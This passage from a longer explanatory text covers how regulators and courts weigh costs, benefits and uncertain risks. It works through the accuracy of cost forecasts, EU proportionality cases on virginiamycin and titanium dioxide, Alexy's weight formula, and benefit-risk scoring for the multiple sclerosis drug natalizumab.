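The worry about steering also applies to the withdrawal. A low discount rate favours rules whose benefits arrive late, and restoring the 7% rate disfavours them. Two equally dangerous sealants, one assessed in 2024 and the other in 2026, could get different recommendations even if the evidence on how their fumes affect the lungs had not changed.

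The same order also makes it harder to act on a favourable assessment. An agency proposing a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and for fiscal year 2025 the total cost of new regulations, after subtracting savings from repeals, had to be well below zero. This total would include the $30 million cost of the safer solvent but not the nine lives it would save.

### How good the forecasts are

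Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared agencies' cost predictions for 28 rules with later studies of the actual costs. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of only 3. But the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency were often about right on the cost per unit, such as each tonne of pollution removed. When their unit estimates were wrong, they were too high about as often as too low.

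The difference arises because agencies often misjudged how much a rule would change. In a working paper that preceded the article and covered 25 rules, Harrington and colleagues (1999) cite a 1976 coke oven standard that cost industry far less than expected, mainly because companies did not fully comply. If a third of the floor sealant still contained the old solvent, the rule would cost $20 million instead of $30 million and save six people instead of nine, so the cost per life saved would stay the same. A regulator choosing between options should therefore worry more about errors in the unit cost.

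People also find cheaper ways to comply than analysts foresee. Analysts of a rule on sulphur dioxide from power plants assumed cleaning equipment would remove 80% to 85% of the gas, but it removed around 95%. Before the government limited hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, in cattle, officials estimated that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers took precautions and destroyed three.

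The working paper's sample probably exaggerates how often agencies overestimate the costs of rules. Eight of its 25 rules used economic incentives such as tradable pollution permits, which are rare among rules in general, and agencies overestimated the costs of at least seven of those eight. Harrington and colleagues suspect that economists study such rules more often because they are professionally attached to them.

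Agencies also misjudge benefits. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* describes a later set of reviews by the research group Resources for the Future, which found that regulators had overestimated benefits by at least 25% for 10 of 22 rules or requirements. Six estimates were roughly accurate and six were too low. Errors in costs and benefits don't always offset each other. Hahn and Tetlock report that the forecast for a 1987 workplace rule on formaldehyde overstated the costs by a factor of two and the benefits by a factor of at least ten. For the floor sealant, the injury rate at which a ban becomes worthwhile is fifteen times the rate at which the agency should do nothing, so a tenfold error could move the recommendation across most of that range.

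### Whether assessments improve decisions

The Reagan administration came into office intending to scrap a rule that made refiners reduce the lead in petrol, but an assessment helped to change its policy. According to Hahn and Tetlock, analysts found that a tighter limit would produce net benefits of $4 billion to $20 billion over four years, mostly by lowering adults' blood pressure, and the administration adopted a stricter programme than the one it had inherited.

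Across rules in general, they found little evidence of a large effect. They cite a study of 69 regulations proposed between 1967 and 1991, which found that the rules the government rejected were only slightly more expensive per life saved than those it adopted. Of 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 with substantial costs and benefits given in dollars, 14 probably had costs greater than their benefits, on the government's own figures. The cost of saving a life ranged from $100,000 for a CPSC rule on childproof lighters to more than $100 billion for an EPA rule on solid waste.

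Many impact assessments don't estimate net benefits (benefits minus costs), so officials can't use them to identify the option with the largest net benefits. In a study of 74 American assessments, 65% gave a best estimate of total costs but only 12% gave one of net benefits. Among 70 European assessments, the shares were 19% and 13%. The samples and standards differed, so the comparison between continents is rough, but those differences are unlikely to explain why so few assessments on either continent estimated net benefits.

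Hahn and Tetlock still want more impact assessment. They estimate that it costs about $720,000 per major rule, which is small compared with the sums at stake, and suggest that agencies may drop bad ideas early because they know an assessment is coming. This benefit is plausible but unconfirmed, because nobody can count the rules that agencies never proposed.

Newer European evidence is mixed. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's assessments, examined 50 of them in 2023. In its *RSB Annual Report 2023*, the chair reported that overall quality had broadly held up but that the number of negative opinions had risen. The Board's report for 2025, which the Commission published in April 2026, includes a special feature on the difficulty of finding good evidence for assessments. Results were worse in Sweden. The Swedish Better Regulation Council, a similar watchdog, issued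 a record 252 opinions and found 41% of assessments acceptable, down from about 60% in recent years (*Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise*, 2026).

The Commission has also made proposals without full impact assessments. It has agreed with the other EU institutions to assess initiatives it expects to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. Complainants objected that it had not done this for proposals on companies' sustainability duties, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Commission replied that the matters were urgent. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* reports that in November 2025 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, found several procedural shortcomings that together amounted to maladministration.

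None of the three proposals concerned the release of a new product, but a regulator facing an unfamiliar technology will often have good reason to act urgently. Some exception to the analysis requirement is reasonable, since people may be hurt while analysts gather data. The US Department of Transportation set conditions for such an exception in April 2026, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). Its officials must either analyse costs and benefits or give a reasoned explanation of why the expected impact or the safety need makes the analysis unwarranted. They must also justify any rule that goes ahead despite a negative result.

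### Effects without a price

Suppose the sealant's solvent also washes into rivers and harms fish, and nobody has estimated that harm in dollars. The harm isn't in the table above, so it doesn't affect the NPV. Executive Order 12866 directs agencies to consider effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider", but gives no method for adding them to a dollar total.

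Masur and Posner (2016) argue in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* that an agency that leaves some benefits or costs without a value hasn't really compared the two, even if it presents the result as a cost-benefit analysis. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* quotes their warning that missing numbers "may be leading to both under- and over-regulation". Officials may ignore harm to fish, for example, because fish have no price, or may cite that harm to justify a ban that would fail if someone valued the fish. Of 30 major rules that OMB reviewed in fiscal year 2023, excluding those that mainly transfer federal money, 11 did not quantify either costs or benefits.

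Requiring agencies to put in a rough figure would be the natural remedy, but Sunstein points out in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that officials sometimes lack the knowledge to produce one. They may have only a wide range of estimates. Under deep uncertainty they have no probabilities at all, which makes cost-benefit analysis difficult or perhaps impossible. He favours break-even analysis for such cases. Here, that means asking whether the additional harm to fish that a ban would prevent, compared with the safer solvent, is worth more than the $9.5 million separating the two options at 3%.

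The environmental law blog Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) suggests looking to the statute for guidance. If Congress has told an agency to protect the most vulnerable people, officials can give extra weight to unmeasured risks to those people, as the EPA did in one regulation. This gives officials a public reason for the extra weight, but it doesn't settle how much to give, and many statutes offer no useful guidance.

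Officials can also stop assigning money values to benefits they used to price. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing two major air pollutants, ozone and fine particles. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency explained that the old figures had made the benefits seem more certain than the evidence warranted. It said it would keep estimating the tonnes of pollution avoided while it looked for better techniques. McCabe, who helped to write air pollution rules at the EPA under President Obama, objects that decision-makers now have no clear way to compare a rule's costs with its health effects.

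The practical effect may be smaller than the argument suggests, because Congress wrote the Clean Air Act so that the EPA generally sets pollution standards without weighing industry's costs against priced health benefits. Still, if the agency was concerned about false precision, it could have published a range. Omitting the figure avoids misleading readers, but it also withholds the information that even a wide range would have given them, while the costs are still stated in dollars.

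## How a proportionality test works

Judges in the EU and many other legal systems use a proportionality test to compare a restriction's burdens with its benefits without first converting either into money. German courts developed the test from limits on police powers in nineteenth-century Prussia. For example, the maker of a banned product can ask a court to strike down the ban, and the judges then examine it in four steps, all of which it must pass.

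| Step | What judges ask | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Was the authority pursuing a goal that the law allows? | Its stated reasons, and any sign of a different motive |
| Suitability | Does the ban help to achieve the goal? | Studies linking the product to the harm, and experience of similar bans |
| Necessity | Would a less burdensome measure achieve the goal as well? | The effectiveness and cost of the alternatives |
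| Balance | Are the ban's burdens out of proportion to the goal? | The size of the losses on each side, and how certain they are |

The outcome can depend on how the agency words its aim. For the floor sealant in the impact assessment, a safer solvent would prevent nine of ten yearly deaths and a ban would prevent all ten. The ban is necessary if the agency's aim is to prevent every death, but it fails the necessity test if the aim is to prevent most of them, because the solvent would be enough. If the ban passes, judges move to the balance step and consider whether saving one more life a year justifies another $15 million in costs. They usually do this without using the value of a statistical life or any other figure.

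### An antibiotic in animal feed

The EU's Court of First Instance applied the test to incomplete scientific evidence in *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (in English, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, 2002). For more than thirty years, farmers had fed pigs, poultry and other animals small doses of virginiamycin, an antibiotic made only by Pfizer, to help them gain weight faster on less feed. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people. Several related drugs could then stop working. Doctors seldom used these drugs but might need them as a last resort against hospital infections that no longer responded to vancomycin, the main treatment. Both sides agreed that nobody had proved such a transfer of resistance.

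Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998. The European Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition to review the Danish evidence, and in July the committee reported that it was not good enough. The committee found that Denmark had produced no new evidence that resistance moved from animals to people, and that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health there. It shared the general worry about resistant bacteria in livestock, but could not fully assess the risk without measurements of how much resistance was passing to humans. It was firmly convinced that no harm would occur before the assessment was finished, and thought harm very unlikely for some years afterwards. It added that monitoring would detect any significant rise in resistance in the meantime.

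In December the Council, which represents EU governments, banned virginiamycin anyway, along with three other antibiotics. It accepted much of the committee's analysis but not its conclusion. It cited a new Danish experiment in which a resistance gene moved between strains of a gut bacterium in live rats, and reports in which bodies such as the World Health Organization had recommended ending the practice. Its main reason for not waiting was that resistance is almost irreversible, so monitoring might detect the problem too late for anyone to fix it.

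Pfizer argued that the Council could not simply overrule the scientific committee. The judges disagreed, because the committee had scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate, and deciding what risk society should bear was a political responsibility. Still, an institution that departs from expert advice must explain why, at a scientific level "at least commensurate with that of the opinion in question" (quoted in Segnana, 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). The Council could meet this standard partly by citing the committee's own reasoning.

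The Council's reliance on the rat experiment was a weak point. The Commission's independent scientific committee had said only that the experiment added no new information. According to Segnana, the judges held that this remark was not a scientific opinion, because the committee had given no reasons, and that the institutions should normally have obtained a proper one. They excused the omission as exceptional, reasoning that the institutions already knew enough to interpret the experiment themselves. This was generous to the Council, given the committee's view of the experiment.

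The judges held that an authority needs some scientific support for thinking that a harm might happen, though not proof, before it can ban a product. It cannot act on mere conjecture or insist on "zero risk", according to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), which reprints the court's press release.

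With the risk established to that standard, Pfizer lost at every step of the proportionality test:

- **Legitimate aim.** Pfizer alleged that the institutions only wanted to look good in the press. The judges found no evidence of this, and added that restoring consumers' confidence could itself be an important aim. On that view, almost any ban on a product that worries the public would pass.
- **Suitability.** Pfizer blamed resistance mainly on doctors' overuse of antibiotics. The judges replied that a ban could still help, even if governments also needed to change how doctors prescribed. Industry groups predicted that farmers would use more antibiotics to treat sick animals. Sweden had banned antibiotic growth promoters in 1986, and after about three difficult years its farmers had improved hygiene and were using fewer antibiotics overall. Productivity had also recovered, except for a 2%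 shortfall in pig farming. But Swedish farms were less crowded than Danish or Dutch ones, so the judges accepted that other countries might have more trouble.
- **Necessity.** Pfizer proposed waiting for more research, as the United States and Australia had done, or else having vets control the doses, lowering the age limit for treated animals, or phasing the drug out. The judges held that the institutions could put health ahead of finishing the research, and that Pfizer had not shown that the other measures would work, given that resistance persists long after farmers stop using a drug.
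- **Balance.** The judges accepted that the ban had serious economic consequences for Pfizer, but they gave public health priority over economic interests. Farmers could raise animals without antibiotics, though at a higher cost, and four other growth promoters stayed on the market. The ban was also provisional, and most countries had six months to adjust.

The EPA had to examine milder options before it could ban asbestos. In *Pfizer*, the challenger had to show that a milder measure would have protected people, which was hard to do with the same incomplete science that had led to the ban. The Council did not need its own cost-benefit analysis because Dutch and Swedish reports had already covered the economic effects.

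Pfizer also complained that the Council had treated like cases differently by leaving other antibiotics on sale. The judges disagreed that the cases were alike, because doctors did not use those antibiotics and nobody had linked them to resistance against human medicines. They added that Pfizer would have lost even if the Council should have banned the others too, because a company cannot overturn a lawful ban by showing that the authority wrongly spared a rival.

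### The Commission's conditions for precaution

The EU's general criteria for such bans are in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which appeared after the virginiamycin ban but before the judgment. The precautionary principle is the view that a lack of scientific certainty does not by itself rule out protective action. Before relying on it, an authority must identify a possible harm, have scientists evaluate it as completely as they can, and establish how uncertain they are. Any measure it then takes must be:

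- proportional to the level of protection the authority has chosen;
- non-discriminatory, so that it treats comparable situations alike;
- consistent with earlier measures in similar circumstances;
- based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, including an economic analysis where that is appropriate and possible;
- open to review as the science develops;
- able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

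The virginiamycin ban meets most of the criteria on this list. The Council required the Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000 in light of continuing research. The EU never lifted it, and since 2006 it has barred farmers from using any antibiotic to promote growth.

The last condition can reverse the burden of proof. According to EUR-Lex's summary *The precautionary principle*, consumers must usually show that a product on the market is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. An authority acting as a precaution may instead require the maker to prove that the product is not dangerous, but it must decide this case by case. No maker could meet that burden if the authority took it literally. The *Pfizer* judges observed that nobody can prove scientifically that adding antibiotics to feed carries no present or future risk.

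The conditions also leave the most important choice, the level of protection, to the authority. A measure has to be proportional to that level, so a government that tolerates one extra death in a million can justify a ban that a government tolerating one in ten thousand could not. The *Pfizer* judges accepted this too, and treated the American and Australian decisions to wait as choices by societies with a different view of acceptable risk.

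### Titanium dioxide and the missing factor

EU judges leave political choices to the authority, but they can be strict about how it handles evidence. In 2016 a French health agency proposed that the EU classify titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paints, medicines and toys, as a carcinogen when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee supported a milder classification in 2017, and in 2019 the Commission classified certain fine powders of the pigment as suspected carcinogens.

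Manufacturers and users sued, and much of the dispute concerned one experiment in which rats that breathed the dust developed lung tumours. If the rats had inhaled so much dust that their lungs could no longer clear it, the overload might have caused the tumours, and the experiment would have been a poor guide to the pigment's own effects. To check for overload, the committee calculated the dust's volume by dividing its mass by the density of single particles. But very fine particles clump together with gaps between them, so a clump is less dense than its particles. If the clumps were half as dense, the same mass of dust would fill twice the space, and lungs that had seemed able to clear it might have been overloaded.

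The General Court, as the Court of First Instance is now called, annulled the classification in November 2022. France and the Commission appealed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025) reports that they lost on 1 August 2025, although the higher court agreed that the General Court had exceeded its role by making its own scientific assessment of whether the density figure was appropriate. The annulment stood because the committee had left out a relevant factor by not examining whether clumping affected the calculation.

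Under this ruling, judges may fault scientists for overlooking a relevant fact but may not correct what they conclude from it. This distinction is less clear than it seems, because a judge who calls clumping relevant must already believe that it could change the result, which is a small scientific judgment. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, thought that the General Court had simply disagreed with the committee's method, and would have allowed the appeal on that point.

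In *Pfizer*, the Council rejected its scientists' conclusion and won, but in the pigment case the Commission followed its scientists and lost. In both cases, the judges checked whether the authority had considered the relevant evidence and reasoned from it properly, not whether the product was dangerous. An expert committee's support did not make up for a gap in the committee's reasoning. The judges did not weigh the pigment's usefulness against the risk of cancer, because this kind of classification depends on whether a substance can cause cancer, not on its benefits.

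### What judges leave to the authority

The judges decided both cases on whether the authority had made a "manifest error", meaning an obvious misjudgment, rather than on whether they would have reached the same conclusion. They also check for misuse of power and for decisions that clearly exceed the authority's discretion, but they do not redo the assessment. American courts are similarly reluctant to replace an agency's judgment with their own when they review a decision for arbitrariness.

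This leaves the authority free to set the acceptable level of risk, choose between competing scientific views, and decide how much economic loss the protection is worth. The authority can win even if one of its arguments is weak. The Council claimed that meat imported from countries that allowed virginiamycin posed a negligible risk. The Court of First Instance agreed with Pfizer that the import figures did not show this, but upheld the ban because the risk from meat produced in Europe was still plausibly much larger.

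Necessity should constrain an authority the most of the four steps, because it requires a comparison with specific alternatives, which outsiders can check. But practice varies between countries. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Constitutional Court, observed in a 2007 comparison that when Canadian judges reject a law, they mostly do so at the necessity step, while German judges more often reach the balance step and decide there. In EU disputes over uncertain risks, the necessity step constrains the authority much less if the challenger has to prove that an alternative would work. The duty to consider the evidence carefully and give reasons may then constrain the authority more than the four steps do. The Commission lost the titanium dioxide case on that duty, though two judgments are weak evidence for a general ranking.

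### Putting numbers on the balance

At the balance step in *Pfizer*, the judges gave priority to health without explaining how much more it counted than Pfizer's losses. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, has tried to show that such a conclusion can have a rational structure. Applied to the antibiotic, with health as interest 1 and the freedom to do business as interest 2, his weight formula is:

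W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

- **I is the intensity of interference**, or how badly an interest would suffer. For business, this is the loss that the ban would cause. For health, it is the loss that would follow if there were no ban. A light interference scores 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4.
- **A is the abstract weight**, or how important the interest is in general, apart from the facts of the case.
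- **R is the reliability of the evidence** for each loss. It is 1 if the evidence is reliable, ½ if the claim is only plausible, and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false.

The ban is justified if W is above 1, because health then carries more weight, and disproportionate if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, the two sides have equal weight, and Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

The EU judges did not use the formula, so any scores for the antibiotic are illustrative. Losing a last-resort drug would be a serious harm to health, which scores 4. Suppose health has twice the abstract weight of business freedom, since the judges gave it priority. The evidence for Pfizer's loss is reliable, because a company that cannot sell its product in Europe loses those sales. The other two scores are debatable. Pfizer's loss might be serious, or only moderate given that the ban was provisional and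 covered only one region. The transfer of resistance to humans might be plausible, as the Council believed, or merely not evidently false, which is closer to the committee's view.

| | Transfer is plausible (½) | Transfer is not evidently false (¼) |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer's loss is serious (4) | W = 1, legislature may choose | W = ½, ban fails |
| Pfizer's loss is moderate (2) | W = 2, ban is justified | W = 1, legislature may choose |

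The judges called the economic consequences serious and thought reliable data supported a link nobody had yet proved. That would put the case in the top left of the table, where the legislature may choose, and the judges did defer to the Council. But the result depends heavily on the abstract weights. If health and business freedom had equal weight, every value of W would halve, and the ban would survive only in the bottom left, where the result would be a tie.

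Alexy's multiplication resembles the expected loss in Judge Hand's formula, but reliability is not the same as probability. If excellent studies show that a product kills one user in a million, the evidence is reliable and R is 1, even though the harm is very unlikely. Anyone using Alexy's formula would have to account for the low probability in the intensity score, and two careful people might do so differently.

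A more basic objection is that the scores have no common unit. Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional scholar, argued in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009) that balancing gives a false impression of neutral measurement and hides the moral arguments that judges should have openly. In the antibiotic case, a serious loss for Pfizer might mean closing a factory, while a serious loss to health means that patients die of infections doctors could once treat. Both losses score 4 only because people call both "serious".

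Endicott defines arbitrariness as a lack of reason. He also thinks "balancing" is a misleading metaphor when no scale can measure the interests involved. If judges have no rational basis for preferring one side, their decision looks like the arbitrary rule the test was supposed to prevent. But he does not conclude that judges should stop deciding such cases. Interests can conflict even when nobody can measure them, and a legal system can have good reasons for giving somebody the job of settling the conflict.

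Alexy replies that judges compare how important health and trade are under the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. This gives them a common point of view, from which people can argue rationally about whether an interference is light or serious. For instance, making tobacco companies print health warnings is a light interference with their trade, whereas banning tobacco would be a serious one. The danger of smoking is also serious. The numbers in the formula only represent such judgments. He compares the formula to a rule of logic, which shows what follows from a set of premises but does not supply them.

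This is convincing for cigarette warnings, where hardly anyone would dispute the scores, but less helpful for the antibiotic. The EU treaties require a high level of health protection but do not specify how large a business loss must be to outweigh a plausible threat to a rarely used drug. Judges who disagree about that could use the formula to find which score they disagree on, as two safety inspectors can with the European risk matrix, but they would still have to decide that score by argument.

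## How drug regulators weigh benefits against risks

In *Pfizer*, a drug company bore the losses for the public's benefit. Drug regulators usually have an easier comparison, because the patients who run a medicine's risks are also the ones who may benefit. Makers must also test a medicine on patients before selling it, so the evidence is better than it was for the antibiotic in that case. Regulators still have to decide how many prevented attacks of an illness justify one death.

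Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, required that kind of decision several times. In the most common form of the disease, patients have attacks of neurological symptoms, called relapses, and recover at least partly between them, but disability tends to build up over the years. The FDA approved natalizumab in 2004. Its makers suspended sales in 2005 because some patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection caused by a common, usually harmless virus. According to *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment*, PML may kill 20% of the people it affects and seriously disable 40% of the survivors.

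Nixon, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *IMI WP5 Report 1:b:iv Benefit-Risk Wave 1 case study report*, used the drug to test methods of weighing benefits against risks. They count three early cases of PML, one of which investigators had first mistaken for a brain tumour. Patients wanted the drug back, and in 2006 the FDA let it return under restricted distribution and strict measures to limit the risk. The EU approved it the same year, for patients with highly active disease.

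### The FDA's four rows

US law requires a new drug to be safe and effective. Since any drug can harm someone, the FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients it is meant for. Under FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), reviewers set out this comparison in a table with four rows, and in each row they keep the evidence apart from what they conclude from it. A reviewer looking at natalizumab in 2011 might have filled it in like this:

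| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Relapses are unpredictable, and disability tends to accumulate | The disease is serious, so some risk is acceptable |
| Current treatment options | Older drugs help modestly; no trial had compared them directly with natalizumab | Patients who still relapse on older drugs have few alternatives |
| Benefit | Over two years, 28% of patients relapsed, against 54% on placebo; longer-term effects are less certain | The benefit is large and matters to patients |
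| Risk and risk management | About 1.5 patients in 1,000 develop PML, and the risk rises after two years | Warnings and monitoring can reduce the harm but not remove it |

The agency uses the rows on the condition and existing treatments to help decide how much risk to accept. It accepts more risk from a drug for a serious disease with no good treatment than from a preventive medicine for healthy people. For the benefit row, reviewers consider whether the trial measured something that matters to patients, how large the effect was and how long it lasted. For the risk row, they consider how severe, likely and reversible each harm is, and whether the proposed precautions would work outside a trial.

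Reviewers then write an overall conclusion without using a formula or cut-off. The Niskanen Center (2017), a think tank, called this approach systematic but complained that it leaves the specific standards for approval unclear. Congress told the FDA in 2012 to adopt a structured framework, but added that this did not alter the approval criteria. The table therefore organises the judgment without making the standard more precise.

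FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018) describes an outside evaluation of 43 applications, in which three-quarters of the staff interviewed thought the table had some value for organising their thinking or recording a recommendation. An FDA expert also wrote mock tables from the detailed clinical reviews, without seeing the original tables, and the two sets matched well. The match is good evidence that the tables summarise the reviews accurately, but the comparison didn't test whether another team would have made the same decision.

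The agency also bases its decision on the intended patients as a whole. It may refuse a drug that some well-informed patients would choose to take if most patients would gain little and nobody can identify in advance the few who would gain more.

### The effects table and the score

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, includes an effects table in its assessment reports. The table lists a drug's main favourable and unfavourable effects beside those of an alternative, so that readers can compare their size and certainty. Nixon (2015), in *From Qualitative to Quantitative Benefit-Risk Decision-Making*, gives one for natalizumab, which includes these figures per 1,000 patients over two years:

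| Outcome | Natalizumab | Placebo | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one relapse | 276 | 537 | −261 (−326 to −195) |
| Worsening disability | 113 | 230 | −117 (−124 to −110) |
| PML | 1.5 | 0 | +1.5 (0 to 3) |
| Raised liver enzymes | 50 | 40 | +10 (−19 to 36) |
| Infusion or injection reactions | 236 | 0 | +236 (202 to 269) |

An effects table doesn't say whether 261 fewer patients with relapses are worth 1.5 cases of PML. *Multi-criteria decision analysis* is a scoring method that answers this by giving each outcome a weight. Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips (2022), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*, report that the EMA uses it to supplement its usual process in complex cases. The score of a treatment is:

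V = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the measured result for outcome i, such as the number of relapses. The function vᵢ converts that result into a value from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and wᵢ is the outcome's weight. The weights normally add up to 1.

For relapses, Nixon set the worst level at two per patient over two years and the best at none. Patients on placebo averaged 1.46 relapses, which gives a value of 1 − 1.46/2, or 0.27. Patients on natalizumab averaged 0.47, which gives about 0.77. For PML, the worst level is every patient getting it and the best is nobody getting it, so a rate of 1.5 in 1,000 has a value of 0.9985. Nixon's worked example uses three outcomes from a longer list:

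| Outcome | Weight | Placebo (weight × value) | Natalizumab (weight × value) | Effect on natalizumab's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relapses | 0.08 | 0.022 | 0.061 | +0.040 |
| PML | 0.54 | 0.540 | 0.539 | −0.001 |
| Infusion or injection reactions | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.023 | −0.007 |
| Total | | 0.59 | 0.62 | +0.03 |

Natalizumab has the highest overall score, even though progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) has by far the largest weight. The weight reflects how bad it would be if every patient got PML, but almost none do. Infusion reactions lower the drug's score about nine times as much as PML does, because nearly a quarter of patients have them.

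The size of that penalty depends on whether "placebo" means a dummy infusion or no treatment. In the trial, 18% of patients on dummy infusions also had reactions, but Nixon entered zero for placebo, presumably because untreated patients have no infusions. If he had counted only the excess over that 18%, the penalty would have been about three-quarters smaller.

### Changing the weights

The weights came from two members of the European Multiple-Sclerosis Platform, a patient organisation. Nixon and colleagues wanted them to decide as a regulator would on patients' behalf, but the members felt unable to do that and gave their own values. They imagined every outcome at its worst level, chose the one they would most want to improve to its best level, and gave it 100 points. They then scored the others against it.

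The weights are easier to judge when converted into numbers of relapses or infusion reactions. Preventing two relapses has a weight of 0.08, or 0.04 per relapse, which makes a case of PML as bad as 13 or 14 relapses. It is also as bad as 18 infusion reactions, which seems low for an infection that may kill one in five patients. Nixon and colleagues warn that people may underestimate harms they have never experienced and recommend testing other weights.

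They also tried to estimate the weight implied by the 2005 withdrawal, by comparing the rate of PML at the time with the number of patients the drug had saved from worsening disability. This gave PML a weight of 3.2, about six times the patients' figure. The inference is doubtful because the makers suspended sales before anyone knew how common PML would be. They may have feared a higher rate rather than considered each case worse.

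The next table shows natalizumab's lead over placebo for different weights, using the same three outcomes and leaving the weight on infusion reactions unchanged. The weights no longer add up to 1, but this doesn't affect which treatment scores higher. The last column also uses a higher PML rate of one in 250, the figure in *New Algorithms Improving PML Risk Stratification in MS Patients Treated With Natalizumab*.

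| Weight on relapses | PML weight 0.54, 1.5 cases in 1,000 | PML weight 3.2, 1.5 cases in 1,000 | PML weight 3.2, 4 cases in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | +0.032 | +0.028 | +0.020 |
| 0.04 | +0.012 | +0.008 | about 0 |
| 0.02 | +0.002 | −0.002 | −0.010 |

Halving the weight on relapses reduces natalizumab's advantage over placebo far more than multiplying the weight on progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) by six. At the lower rate, natalizumab prevents about 660 relapses for every case of PML it causes. With the patients' weights for the other outcomes, and after allowing for infusion reactions, a case of PML would have to be as bad as about 540 relapses before placebo scored better.

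The table leaves out worsening disability, which is the same as giving it no weight. Nixon and colleagues gave it a weight of roughly 0.05 in their full analysis. Including it would raise every figure in the table by about 0.006, and only the bottom right figure would then be clearly negative. In the full analysis, they found that natalizumab stayed ahead of placebo even when they doubled the rate of PML and used the weight of 3.2.

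### Why the comparison is possible

These calculations rely on conditions that many other technologies don't meet. The main natalizumab trial enrolled 942 patients and gave some of them a placebo. Multiple sclerosis varies so much that a patient may have a good year without treatment, so doctors could not have measured the drug's effect by watching only the people who took it.

Regulators also have to define the patient group. The EU approved natalizumab for people whose disease stayed highly active despite interferon beta, an older drug, and for people with severe disease that was worsening rapidly. These patients had more to gain than someone with mild symptoms, so the same risk of PML was easier to justify.

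The result also depends on the *comparator*, the alternative against which regulators judge the drug. Natalizumab spared about 120 patients in 1,000 from worsening disability compared with placebo, but only about 30 compared with interferon beta-1a. Under the patients' weights, one case of PML counted as much as ten cases of worsening disability. At a rate of one case in 250 patients, or 4 in 1,000, PML would offset the benefit of preventing 40 cases of worsening disability, more than the 30 that natalizumab prevents compared with interferon. Natalizumab would still come out ahead overall because it prevents more relapses. But no trial had compared the two drugs directly, so Nixon and colleagues had to combine results from separate trials of different patients.

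Trials are too small to measure rare harms well. In the placebo-controlled trials, 1,617 people with multiple sclerosis took natalizumab. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, a group that size has about a one in five chance of containing no cases. Trials can also be too short. The FDA approved natalizumab in 2004 on one year of results, but the risk of PML, a serious brain infection, rises markedly after two years of treatment.

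Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval, from doctors' reports, further studies and the medical literature. By January 2010 they knew of 31 confirmed cases of PML in patients taking natalizumab, 23 of them in people who had taken it for more than two years. The EMA's expert committee reviewed the drug again and decided that its benefits still outweighed its risks for patients with highly active disease. It recommended clearer information for patients and doctors to help them recognise PML early.

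Later evidence showed that the risk varies between patients. According to *Updates and advances in multiple sclerosis neurotherapeutics*, it is higher in people who have antibodies to the virus, have taken natalizumab for more than two years, or have previously used drugs that suppress the immune system. A doctor can now advise a patient without the antibodies differently from one with all three risk factors, whereas the score uses one average risk for both.

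Collecting evidence helps only if the regulator can act on it. The FDA can require stronger warnings, further studies or a *risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*, a safety programme that can restrict who supplies a drug. In rare cases it can withdraw approval. These powers also make it safer to approve a drug early. Under *accelerated approval*, the FDA may accept more uncertainty about a drug for a serious disease with unmet needs, usually on condition that the maker confirms the benefit later. The EU's conditional marketing authorisation is similar, but it expires after a year unless regulators renew it.

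### The dispute over numerical weights

Citeline's *Benefit-Risk Math* reported in 2019 that a group of large drug companies had been pressing the FDA for more than a decade to adopt a quantitative formula. The agency had explained its reluctance in *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013). It said that setting weights involves many judgments that are "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary", and it feared that a complex model would hide these judgments from people trying to follow its reasoning. It also thought such models work best for yes-or-no decisions, while many of its own decisions depend on what conditions it can attach.

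The natalizumab example partly supports this. PML hardly affected the result, but a reader who sees that it carries 54% of the weight could easily assume that it dominated. A model that compares natalizumab only with placebo also leaves out restricted distribution, unless analysts add it as a separate option and estimate how many PML cases it would prevent.

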